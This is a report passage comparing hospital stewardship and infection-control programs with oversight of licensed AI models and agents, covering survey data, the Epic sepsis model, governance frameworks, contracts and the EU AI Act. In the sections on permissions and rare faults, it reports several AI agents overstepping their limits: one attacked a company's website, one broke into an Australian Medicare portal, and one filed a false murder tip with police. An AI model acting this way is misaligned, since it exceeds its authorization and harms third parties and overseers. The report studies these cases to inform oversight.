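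Talbot and colleagues suggest starting with a baseline for physician time, such as 0.50 FTE for a 250-bed hospital, and adding more if the hospital is unusually busy or treats complicated patients, such as transplant recipients. They acknowledge that the baseline is largely expert opinion. It also comes from societies whose members would fill the posts, so the exact numbers warrant some caution. The baseline covers only infection control, because Talbot and colleagues think stewardship needs its own staff.

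More usefully, they explain what the hours are for. The federal rules require an "active" infection control program, and a hospital can meet that standard with a committee that reviews policies and reports the required figures. An effective program also examines every infection for lapses in practice and works with ward staff to fix them. In some hospitals, the physician's only role is to chair the committee that periodically approves policies. Talbot and colleagues say a program led this way can't be considered effective.

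They also want leaders to have protected time, meaning hours that the hospital doesn't fill with other work. A physician with a few paid hours a month tends to act as an outside consultant, while the nurse who runs the program does everything else. The nurse may also have little time to plan if the budget counts them as an ordinary team member with wards to cover. In the 2016 stewardship survey, only 57% of physicians and 73% of pharmacists had stewardship in their job description.

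Programs also need spare capacity. Talbot and colleagues note that hospitals often staff infection control for expected daily work, not for outbreaks. Reported infection rates rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, when overwhelmed hospitals paid less attention to basic precautions.

Only 16% of the stewardship programs that Doernberg and colleagues surveyed had data analysts, for an average of a quarter of a full-time post, and 13% had administrative support. Pharmacists prepared 79% of the reports on antibiotic use and resistance, and analysts prepared 5%. This work left pharmacists less time to review charts. The reports may also have done little good, because most went to hospital committees and only 25% of programs regularly showed them to the clinicians treating patients.

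Software can do some of this work. About 64% of programs had a separate stewardship tool, for example to find patients on restricted drugs. Those programs had about twice the odds of reporting a success, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Staff still have to act on what the software finds, and they have spent two to three hours a day reviewing such alerts and another hour or two contacting doctors about them. Most programs in the survey gave feedback on no more than 15 patients a day. In a 300-bed hospital at 70% occupancy, where about 105 patients would be on antibiotics, that is at most one in seven of them.

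### Hospitals too small for a specialist

The staffing ratios don't work for small hospitals. For a hospital with 25 occupied beds, the Veterans Health Administration's formula gives 10 hours a week of a pharmacist's time and 2.5 hours of a physician's. A local pharmacist can probably find the 10 hours, but no infectious disease physician will move to a rural town for 2.5 hours of work a week. Talbot and colleagues report that nearly 80% of US counties had no infectious disease physician in 2017.

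Small hospitals can give much of the work to non-specialists. Pumtong and colleagues describe this as common in poorer countries, where general doctors, pharmacists and nurses review prescriptions against written protocols. If they can reach a specialist, they refer difficult cases, such as infections resistant to several drugs. Talbot and colleagues suggest something similar for infection control in small American hospitals, which would have one trained specialist and a senior doctor, such as the chief medical officer, who takes a course and gets dedicated time for the work.

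The other solution is for hospitals to share a specialist. Under the same formula, ten hospitals with 25 patients each would together need about 0.6 of a physician, which might be enough work to attract someone to a part-time job. Health systems that own several hospitals are well placed to do this. Of the 191 programs in the 2016 survey that belonged to such a system, 10% ran stewardship centrally and another 41% divided it between the system and the hospital.

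Independent hospitals can join a network such as the Duke Antimicrobial Stewardship Outreach Network, based in North Carolina, which supports community hospitals that don't have their own experts. It offers them specialist advice, training, and analysis of their antibiotic use, which they can compare with other hospitals'. A network also spreads the cost of data analysts, whom few hospitals employ for stewardship on their own.

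Evidence on remote stewardship is encouraging but limited. After infectious disease specialists in Brazil began reviewing antibiotic orders through a secure website, appropriate prescribing increased significantly and a highly resistant form of *Acinetobacter* became less common. As in the other studies of resistance, something else may have caused part of that decline. Pumtong and colleagues report that remote pharmacists and video consultations have kept programs running in hospitals without specialists. This is useful, but it doesn't show how much prescribing improved. The randomized trial in 15 community hospitals supports giving small hospitals access to specialists, since antibiotic use fell most where specialists oversaw the restricted drugs.

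Talbot and colleagues expect remote experts to be less useful than people on site, who can more easily talk to ward staff and hospital leaders. That fits the stewardship evidence on advice given in person. The most promising arrangement is probably a remote specialist working with a pharmacist in the hospital. The specialist can decide how to treat an unusual infection, and the pharmacist knows which doctor to call and notices when nobody has followed the advice.

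## How well do hospitals already oversee the AI they license?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI have tested at least some of it on their own data, but far fewer do so consistently. Predictive AI is software that estimates the chance of an event, such as a fall or a missed appointment. In 2024, 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models checked most or all of them for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*). Another 32.6% did none of these three things for most of their models.

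Hospitals are the closest existing test of the 2020 proposal. Many already have a committee responsible for AI, and most license at least some of the AI they use. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their electronic health record software.

### How a committee handles one tool

Duke University's health system runs one of the better-known programs for overseeing AI. A model must pass several checkpoints before it goes into use, and Duke had 52 models under this system when it published a description (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*). Hussein and colleagues compared Duke's framework with others published between 2019 and 2024 and identified the steps they share.

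Suppose a surgical ward asks for a licensed model that predicts which patients will fall. The committee, which includes clinicians, data scientists, lawyers and ideally patients, first asks how the ward prevents falls now and what the model should improve. It then rates the risk. Errors in predicting missed appointments may waste a clinic's time, but a fall model that overlooks a frail patient can lead to a broken hip, so the committee examines the fall model more closely.

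The hospital then validates the model locally. The provider hands over its own accuracy and bias results, and the hospital's analysts run the model on past patients whose outcomes they know. If it does well, they run it silently on current patients, which means the software calculates scores but nurses don't see them. A silent run can expose problems that don't show up in old records. For example, the model may depend on a measurement that nurses usually enter into the chart hours after taking it.

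If the committee approves the model, nurses get training and a way to report errors, and analysts keep checking its performance. Nurses will watch the flagged patients more closely, and if that prevents falls, the model's correct warnings will look like false alarms. An analyst who looked only at accuracy might then retire a model that was working. The committee therefore needs to track the number of falls too, and decide in advance which results would make it switch the model off.

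This oversight is closer to managing an antibiotic formulary than to daily stewardship. The committee decides whether the ward may have the tool, but nobody reviews a flagged patient's chart to check whether the nurse responded sensibly. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* proposes bedside checks of that kind, but the national surveys don't measure whether hospitals carry them out.

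The published frameworks are also poorly suited to the AI that hospitals buy. Hussein and colleagues found that the frameworks gave more attention to developing and training models than to evaluating products from outside.

### The Epic sepsis model

University of Michigan researchers examined a sepsis alert that hundreds of hospitals used. It came from Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan's academic hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them.

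Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. At Michigan it was 0.63. With the alert threshold that the researchers examined, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the flagged patients had sepsis:

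843 ÷ 6,971 ≈ 12%

Nurses and doctors had already caught many of these 843 cases without the model. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. Tuning the threshold would have had limited benefit. Lowering it catches more cases but also causes more false alarms, and no choice of threshold changes the area under the curve, which is calculated across all of them.

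In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't describe the current version, but they show why a hospital can't rely on complaints from the wards to find a bad model. Nurses notice false alarms but have no way of noticing a missing alarm, and the missed cases were the more dangerous failure.

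The gap between a provider's figures and local results isn't unique to Epic. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Its area under the curve was above 0.95 on public datasets but about 0.70 in real hospitals, where it stayed near that level for 19 weeks. Monitoring alone would have shown stable performance and raised no alarm. Only a comparison with the original claims would have revealed the problem, which is a good reason to test before launch as well as after.

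### What the national surveys found

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital technology. The 2024 survey went to 4,376 nonfederal general hospitals, and 51.5% replied. The figures below are weighted to represent all the hospitals surveyed. "Most" means the hospital answered "most" or "all" when asked what share of its models it had evaluated.

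| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses predictive AI within its health record system | 66% | 71% |
| Of those hospitals, tests most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Of those hospitals, tests most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Of those hospitals, monitors most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

The 2024 row on use is based on 2,080 hospitals, and the other rows are based on 1,587 that used predictive AI. Everson and colleagues report lower figures from the same survey (65.6% for accuracy, 52.9% for bias and 53.3% for monitoring) because they counted 1,752 hospitals, including those whose models run outside the health record.

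People often quote figures from 2023, but testing has become more common since then, especially for bias. The trade outlet MedTech Dive reported that 65% of hospitals used predictive models that year and that 61% of those tested them for accuracy. Articles still cite the 2023 figure of 44% for bias testing.

More worryingly, 21% of hospitals that used predictive AI answered "don't know" in 2024 when asked about bias testing. For accuracy it was 15%, and for monitoring 18%. Since 74% had tested at least some models for bias, only about 5% said they had tested none. The person answering was supposed to be whoever knew most about the hospital's technology, so in about one hospital in five, either nobody was testing for bias or the technology staff hadn't heard about the testing.

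Some of the answers other than "don't know" may overstate how much hospitals evaluate their AI. Hospitals fill in the survey themselves, and a single test three years ago could count as an evaluation. The question also covers data from the hospital "or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because its parent company had tested the model on patients in another city.

In 2024, nearly three-quarters of hospitals with predictive AI said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating it. Of all hospitals with predictive AI, 66% named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department leaders, 56% a committee for clinical decision support, 55% a senior executive and 41% technology staff. Several reviewers can catch more mistakes, but when accountability is shared, each group can more easily assume that another is doing the work. The CDC's Core Elements avoid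 this by requiring a named leader or co-leaders for stewardship.

### Independent hospitals are further behind than small ones

Small hospitals test less than large ones, but the difference between hospitals in multi-hospital systems and independent ones is much bigger. The last three columns cover only hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests most for accuracy | Tests most for bias | Monitors most |
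|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |

The share of hospitals that test most of their models for accuracy differs by 9 points between the smallest and largest hospitals and by 35 points between independent hospitals and those in systems. The share did not improve among independent hospitals, where it was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024, but it rose from 66% to 76% among hospitals in systems.

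A hospital system can test a model once and share the results, so a 50-bed member hospital may have access to analysts it could not hire on its own. That probably explains much of the gap, though some of it may come from the wording of the survey question or from the other resources that systems tend to have. Still, lacking partners to share the work seems to be a bigger obstacle than having few beds.

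### Generative AI

Generative AI, which produces text or other content, has spread quickly. By mid-2024, 31.5% of hospitals had a language model built into their health record system, and another 24.7% planned to add one within a year, according to Everson and colleagues. They think a few uses account for most of this adoption, especially "ambient scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note.

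Hospitals seem to get generative AI largely because their electronic health record supplier offers it. Among hospitals that already used their supplier's predictive models, 47.7% had adopted generative AI, compared with 12.1% of those that used predictive models only from other sources.

Everson and colleagues worry that some hospitals are adopting generative AI without the ability to check it, and their data partly support this. Hospitals with one or two of the three checks on their predictive models adopted generative AI fastest.

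| Checks done on most predictive models | Already using generative AI |
|---|---|
| None | 28.2% |
| One | 61.1% |
| Two | 55.0% |
| All three | 40.2% |

Thorough testing seems to go with some delay in adopting generative AI. Among hospitals that either had it or planned to have it within a year, those doing all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have it already than those doing only one, after adjustment for other characteristics. Hospitals that did all three were still further along in adopting it than those that did none.

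The survey covered testing only for predictive models, so it doesn't show how many hospitals check the notes their AI scribes write. Checking notes also takes different work, because a fall prediction turns out right or wrong within days, but someone has to compare a drafted note with the conversation to discover that it left out an allergy.

More recent figures are less reliable because they come from small market surveys. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) describes a survey of executives at 120 health systems, in which 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* describes a 2025 survey of finance chiefs, in which 70% said they had some kind of AI governance process, up from 41% a year earlier. Only half thought they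 had enough resources to implement AI tools. The governance process could be a full committee or a form that one person signs. Better figures should follow, since the American Hospital Association (2026) has kept its questions on AI in this year's survey.

### From guidance to certification

In September 2025 the Joint Commission published guidance on using AI responsibly, together with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group led by clinicians that includes technology companies. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, summarize its seven elements:

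- policies and a governance structure with suitable expertise, reporting to the hospital's board
- patient privacy, and telling patients when AI affects their care
- data security
- continuing checks on quality, more frequent for tools closer to patient care
- confidential reporting of AI safety events to independent organizations
- assessment of risk and bias before and after launch, using local data
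- training for staff

The list overlaps considerably with the CDC's Core Elements, including leadership, measurement and education. But the CDC also requires action on prescribing itself, such as preauthorization or audit and feedback. The summary of the AI guidance includes no recommendation that hospitals review how individual clinicians use a tool.

The guidance is also vague in places. For instance, patients should be told about AI "when appropriate" and give consent "where and when relevant". Palmieri and colleagues point out that doctors don't ask permission for each device they use, and that whether AI is different is still a hard, open question.

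CHAI followed up in May 2026 with playbooks that set out basic controls in more detail. They cover eight areas, including resources, risk assessments and managing outside suppliers, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. In June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. It certifies an organization's governance and monitoring, not individual AI products, so a certified hospital could still be using a poor sepsis model.

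In August, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the certification (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). It had been refining its AI governance for years, so its certificate reflects that work and gives little evidence about whether certification can improve a weaker hospital. The American College of Radiology plans a separate program to accredit radiology facilities' use of AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

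The AI guidance was not "yet" part of accreditation when Palmieri and colleagues wrote. If it becomes a requirement, as the antibiotic guidance did, experience with the antibiotic guidance suggests that accreditors should ask for specific results, such as how each hospital's sepsis model performed last year, as well as a committee.

### Can small hospitals afford it?

Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many hospitals can follow the guidance, which calls for executives who understand AI, a committee drawn from several professions, and continuous measurement of errors and bias. They think the measurement may be among the most expensive parts. Large academic centers can manage this, but a small community hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the seller. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, according to Palmieri and colleagues, as did about half of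 the general hospitals in Everson's sample.

Even with the money to hire a good analyst, a small hospital would have too few patients for some of the tests. Suppose a rural hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 7% develop sepsis, about the rate in the Michigan study. A year's data would contain 70 cases. If the model caught a third of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. A minority group that made up a tenth of the patients would have about 7 cases, too few to check for bias. The Michigan study had 2,552 cases, enough to measure the detection rate to within about 2 percentage points.

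One reply is that hospitals don't all have to do everything. Leaders of the Joint Commission maintain that the certification can work for small rural clinics as well as major systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). CHAI designed its playbooks to suit clinics with few resources, according to Pennic (2026). Hussein and colleagues offer a five-level scale, from improvised oversight to leading programs, so that a hospital can aim for a level it has the resources to reach. These templates and scales save a hospital from writing its policies from scratch, but they help much less with the cost of monitoring and not at all with the shortage of cases.

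Sharing the work is more promising. Palmieri and colleagues note that hospitals rely on state licensing instead of each assessing every doctor's competence from scratch. They think a rational system would similarly do much of the evaluation of AI once, with authority. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms for hospitals. The Biden administration favored this approach, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that a coalition with so many corporate members could protect the dominant companies and become an unofficial regulator. Palmieri and colleagues also consider giving the Food and Drug Administration a larger role, which would require a much larger budget.

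A central laboratory would have enough cases to test for bias, and it could reject products that don't work anywhere. It couldn't tell a particular hospital how a model will behave with that hospital's patients and record-keeping, which was the problem with the COVID-19 program. A laboratory or health system should probably do the large statistical tests, while each hospital runs a short silent trial to look for obvious failures. A 50-bed hospital could manage the trial if someone had a few hours a week for it.

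Hospitals can also pool their reports of AI errors. In August 2026 the patient safety organization ECRI opened its reporting network to these errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A rural hospital might see a rare failure once in five years and dismiss it as a fluke, but a network of hundreds of hospitals could see it every month. This will only work if staff recognize that the AI caused an error and report it.

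### Has any committee improved outcomes?

No published study appears to show that an AI committee improved patient outcomes. Conteh and colleagues searched for research on the safety and governance of hospital AI up to January 2026 and included 22 studies, mostly observational or qualitative. The only randomized trial among them tested a sepsis algorithm, not a committee. In that trial, 9.0% of patients died in hospital with the algorithm and 21.3% without it. The trial was small, but its result contrasts with Michigan's and suggests that a committee that rejected all sepsis models after 2021 might have turned down a good one.

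Another study in the review followed 70 measures of hospital quality from 2022 to 2025. Hospitals that used AI improved on pneumonia deaths but got worse on readmissions and on following sepsis treatment rules. The study only compared hospitals with and without AI, so it can't show whether AI caused the changes, let alone whether oversight made any difference.

Committees may work despite the lack of evidence. Most are new, and their effects are hard to isolate because hospitals with good committees also tend to have good analysts, newer software and more money. Research on antibiotic committees still has this problem after decades, although many randomized trials have tested the interventions those committees approve. There are few studies of AI committees or of the interventions they approve. The Michigan test showed that local validation can uncover a bad model, but patients benefit only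 if the hospital then changes or withdraws it.

A health system could find out more at modest cost by introducing local testing and monitoring at its hospitals in random order over a year or two, as the trial of discharge antibiotics did with its reviews. Deaths would be too rare to measure well, so the health system could more practically measure missed sepsis cases, false alarms per nurse, and the time taken to correct or switch off a failing model.

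## What can an organization see and change in a model or agent it licenses?

A deployer usually decides which tasks a licensed AI agent gets, what data and tools it can reach, and how much it can spend. The provider trains, updates and eventually retires the model inside the agent, often without showing the deployer what changed. An in-house committee can therefore have a lot of authority over an agent's actions but know little about what causes them.

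Pharmacists don't make vancomycin either, but they can rely on a stable product and on a regulator that has already examined it.

### How a licensed model differs from a licensed drug

In the United States, a drug manufacturer needs the regulator's approval before making a major change to an approved drug, but an AI provider can replace a model overnight. If it does, the results of a hospital's silent trial last month may describe a model the hospital no longer uses.

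Antibiotics can also become less effective as bacteria grow resistant. Hospital laboratories catch this by routinely testing patients' bacteria against the drugs. With AI, both the product and its surroundings can change, so a deployer needs to run its own routine tests.

| | Licensed drug | Licensed model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product stay fixed? | Yes, apart from changes the regulator allows | Only if the provider offers a fixed version, and only until it retires that version |
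| What evidence comes with it? | Studies in patients, and a label with doses and known harms | Mostly the provider's own test results |
| Can the buyer log its use? | Yes, staff record each order and dose | Yes, if the buyer holds the traces |
| Who can withdraw it? | The manufacturer, the regulator or the hospital | The provider, a government or the deployer |

The evidence that comes with an agent is a particular weakness, because good results at the provider's site don't reliably predict how the agent will behave elsewhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine. With improved models and tools, the agent came to do much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live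 fish. The Epic sepsis model showed the same problem.

Many of an agent's tasks also have no single correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that divides limited housing assistance among applicants. A provider can't sum up that kind of work in an accuracy score, so the deployer has to decide what a good result would be.

An AI agent's work can be logged in more detail than a doctor's prescribing. A patient's chart records what the doctor prescribed but often not why. An agent's trace, if the deployer has access to it, can include every document the agent opened and every form it submitted.

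### Who controls what

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back, and can pause for a person's approval. The scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services.

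The provider nearly always owns the model, but either side may run the harness. If the hospital runs the harness for the billing office agent that writes appeals to insurers, it can hold each appeal for approval and store the trace on its own computers. If the provider hosts the whole agent, the hospital can do these things only if the provider offers them.

| Control | Who usually has it |
|---|---|
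| Which tasks the agent gets | Deployer, within the provider's rules on use |
| Data, tools, permissions and spending limits | Deployer |
| Approval before an action | Whoever runs the harness |
| How long to keep the trace | Whoever stores it |
| Shutdown | Both: the deployer can cancel the agent's access to its systems, and the provider can switch off the model |
| Weights (the numbers that training produces) and training | Provider |
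| Safety filters | Provider, though the deployer can add its own |
| New versions and retirement | Provider |

Permissions are probably the deployer's most useful control because they still work after the provider changes the model. If the billing agent can read records but has no way to send anything, that remains true under a new version of the model. But a test result may be out of date as soon as the version changes.

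Permissions limit an agent only if technical barriers enforce them. In one set of evaluations, the instructions given to Anthropic's models described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. A deployer should therefore test its barriers, for example by checking that a supposedly offline agent can't load a web page.

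Permissions also limit an agent much less when one of its approved tools is an unrestricted web connection. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research medical spending broke into an Australian government portal without an account or password. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, so a licensed agent may be less likely to do this.

### What the contract should settle

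Version pinning, which means staying on one dated version of a model instead of moving to the newest, gives a deployer some of the stability that a drug has. Providers that sell access to models through a programming interface commonly offer dated versions. The deployer then has time to test the next version before switching.

A pinned version may cover only the model. If the provider can still change the safety filters or the harness, an agent might start refusing work it used to do, even though its model hasn't changed. The contract should specify which parts stay fixed and require notice of changes to the rest.

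Before retiring a version, the vendor should give the deployer enough notice to test a replacement. If a hospital needs six weeks to run a silent trial, two weeks' notice would force it to either use an untested model or go without one.

A provider's promise of "logs" should also specify what they contain, because a list of times and charges could satisfy it. A reviewer needs the agent's instructions, its steps, the tools it used and the version of the model. The deployer should be able to export these records, because otherwise it could lose them when it changes providers.

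A contract cannot guarantee that a licensed model will stay available. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A hospital usually has some stock of a drug when a shortage begins, but a deployer has no stock of a model that runs on the provider's computers, so it needs a tested substitute or staff who can still do the work themselves.

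Some organizations could instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The provider then can't change or remove the organization's copy, but the organization has to run and secure it, and find and install any fixes.

### Should the deployer have the final say?

Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the deployer should have the final say over what an agent does in its workplace. The rival view is that the provider should have special authority because it understands the model best. Wang attributes a version of that view to Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

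Wang agrees that the provider, or another authority above the deployer, should decide whether to release a model, because the provider sees dangerous capabilities first. But deciding whether to allow a particular action takes local knowledge. If an agent is about to send a file to an outside law firm, for example, someone has to know whether the firm is an approved recipient, whether the account is corporate or personal, and whether anyone has cleared the transfer. The provider knows none of this and usually doesn't bear the consequences. When an action involves both dangerous capabilities and local risks, Wang would require the deployer and the authority above it to agree.

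Regulators and hospitals already divide authority over drugs like this, and few people would want vancomycin's manufacturer to decide which patients get it.

Wang's supporting comparison is less convincing. It rates providers and deployers on six criteria, including how well they know the local context and how early they can see dangerous capabilities, and deployers score higher on five. Wang chose the criteria and assigned the ratings, and acknowledges a possible bias toward one design, Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. This design attaches a certificate to each action, with a record of who approved it and what happened.

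Nobody has tested whether the arrangement prevents harm. Wang lists predictions that could prove the argument wrong, but most concern what companies will want and what governments will write into their guidance. A company could want portable records of its approvals, get them, and still approve bad actions.

Deployers also don't bear all the consequences. If the billing agent sends a patient's records to the wrong insurer, the hospital may pay a fine, but the patient loses their privacy. If whoever bears the consequences should decide, then patients should have a say too, or at least a regulator acting for them.

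Deployers may also lack the information to use their authority well. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology chiefs were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. Wang also cites an index of how much AI companies disclose about their models, on which the average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Wang takes these figures as reasons not to give providers more power, but they are equally reasons to doubt that deployers can judge what they approve. Wang proposes better disclosure by providers, which most deployers can't obtain without legal backing.

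The division of authority is still sound, as long as the agent waits for a decision. Wang distinguishes review that holds an action before it happens from review that is only advisory. The first roughly corresponds to preauthorization, and the second to audit and feedback. Approval in advance matters more for an agent's irreversible actions than it did for most antibiotics, because a doctor can stop a drug partway through a course, but nobody can recall a file that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

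### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act turns part of this division into legal duties. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products and AI used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as the administration of justice. The Act can also apply to companies outside Europe if people use their AI's output in the EU.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. The provider either builds in the oversight measures or specifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely.

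The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out the deployer's side. Among other things, deployers must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system
- suspend the system, and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, if they have reason to think it presents a risk
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities
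- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control"

This gives overseers more power than most stewardship teams have, since very few of those teams can override the treating doctor. The extra power seems justified. A stewardship team defers partly because the doctor has examined the patient and is responsible for the treatment, and overseers have no comparable reason to defer to an agent.

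The rule on logs has a gap, because a deployer that leaves all its traces with the provider controls none that it could keep. The duty to monitor still applies, but monitoring would be shallow without traces.

Companies could also meet the staffing rule only on paper. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that teams tend to cite an organizational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person has time for the work.

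The EU AI Act recognizes that people overseeing AI may trust it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers. Providers have to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias, but awareness probably won't help much if the deployer gives one person more outputs than they can check carefully.

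Not every agent will count as high-risk. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines from May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses across its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if the provider's other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

A deployer that adapts a system to a high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must then give it documentation, information about known ways the system fails, and some technical access for testing. Ordinary deployers have no such right, though they would benefit from the same information. The original provider can also avoid this obligation by clearly specifying that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

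None of these duties under Articles 14 and 26 apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law (EUR-Lex) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons were delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the technical standards meant to help companies comply had appeared by then.

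Systems already on the market before those dates can remain exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. This suits a machine with fixed software, but whether a frequently updated model stays exempt will depend on which updates count as significant.

### Faults too rare for one organization to see

Even a deployer with complete traces sees only its own share of a model's work. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake once in every 100,000 tasks, and an organization gives it 24,000 tasks a year. The chance that the organization sees even one such mistake in a year is:

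1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^24,000 ≈ 21%

If 5,000 organizations use the same model in the same way, the mistake will happen about 1,200 times a year. Most of the organizations won't see it at all, and most of the others will see it once, so only someone who collects their reports could recognize the pattern.

Providers can search far more transcripts than deployers can. According to a headline in The Next Web, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find the four models that had reached the open internet. An organization with 24,000 transcripts a year would need about 20,000 years to collect that many. Anthropic thinks the behavior it found is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

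Large-scale searching can still be slow. In two incidents in 2026, a provider took nearly 12 weeks to tell a public agency what its AI had done. Both involved the providers' own agents, not ones a customer had licensed.

| | Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Police tip website, Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | An internal OpenAI agent | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Its task | Research medical spending | Make up and perform example tasks on random web pages |
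| What it did | Broke in and took public and non-public data | Submitted a form suggesting it might have information about an unsolved murder |
| Date | June 19 | July 18 |
| Provider told the agency | September 10 | October 7 |
| Delay | 83 days | 81 days |

The Australian dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). For Philadelphia, the date of the tip comes from Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and the date Anthropic notified the police comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

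OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs, so at least 29 days of the 83-day delay passed after the company knew. A legal reporting deadline could have shortened that part, but it wouldn't have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patients' records, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor.

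These cases suggest that warnings can arrive months late even from companies with unusually good access to their own traces, though they don't show how long a provider would take to warn a customer about a licensed agent. A deployer that deletes traces after 30 days would have had nothing to check in either case, but keeping them for the EU's six-month minimum would have been enough.

Australia plans to create a regulator that could fine AI companies for failing to "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One of the 18 recommendations the government accepted is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

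Deployers also need somewhere to send their own reports. If every report goes only to the provider, the provider can see the pattern and decide how much to tell everyone else. An independent collector, such as the patient safety organization ECRI for hospitals, avoids this. A useful report would include the model's version and the tools the agent had, since otherwise nobody can tell whether two failures have the same cause.

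Pooled reports are better for discovering a fault than for measuring how often it happens, a limit that drug safety researchers know well. The number of reports depends on how many people notice the problem, and a burst of publicity can double that number without any change in the product.

### Agents that work across organizations

All of this becomes harder when an agent deals with agents that somebody else runs. Reid and colleagues divide deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent, as in an insurer's internal claims-processing system. Under federated governance, several organizations put their agents on a shared platform with agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet on the public internet and no central authority governs them all.

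A stewardship program transfers most easily to the first setting, which resembles a single hospital. A committee there can stop any agent or change its permissions, and can read every trace the committee has kept.

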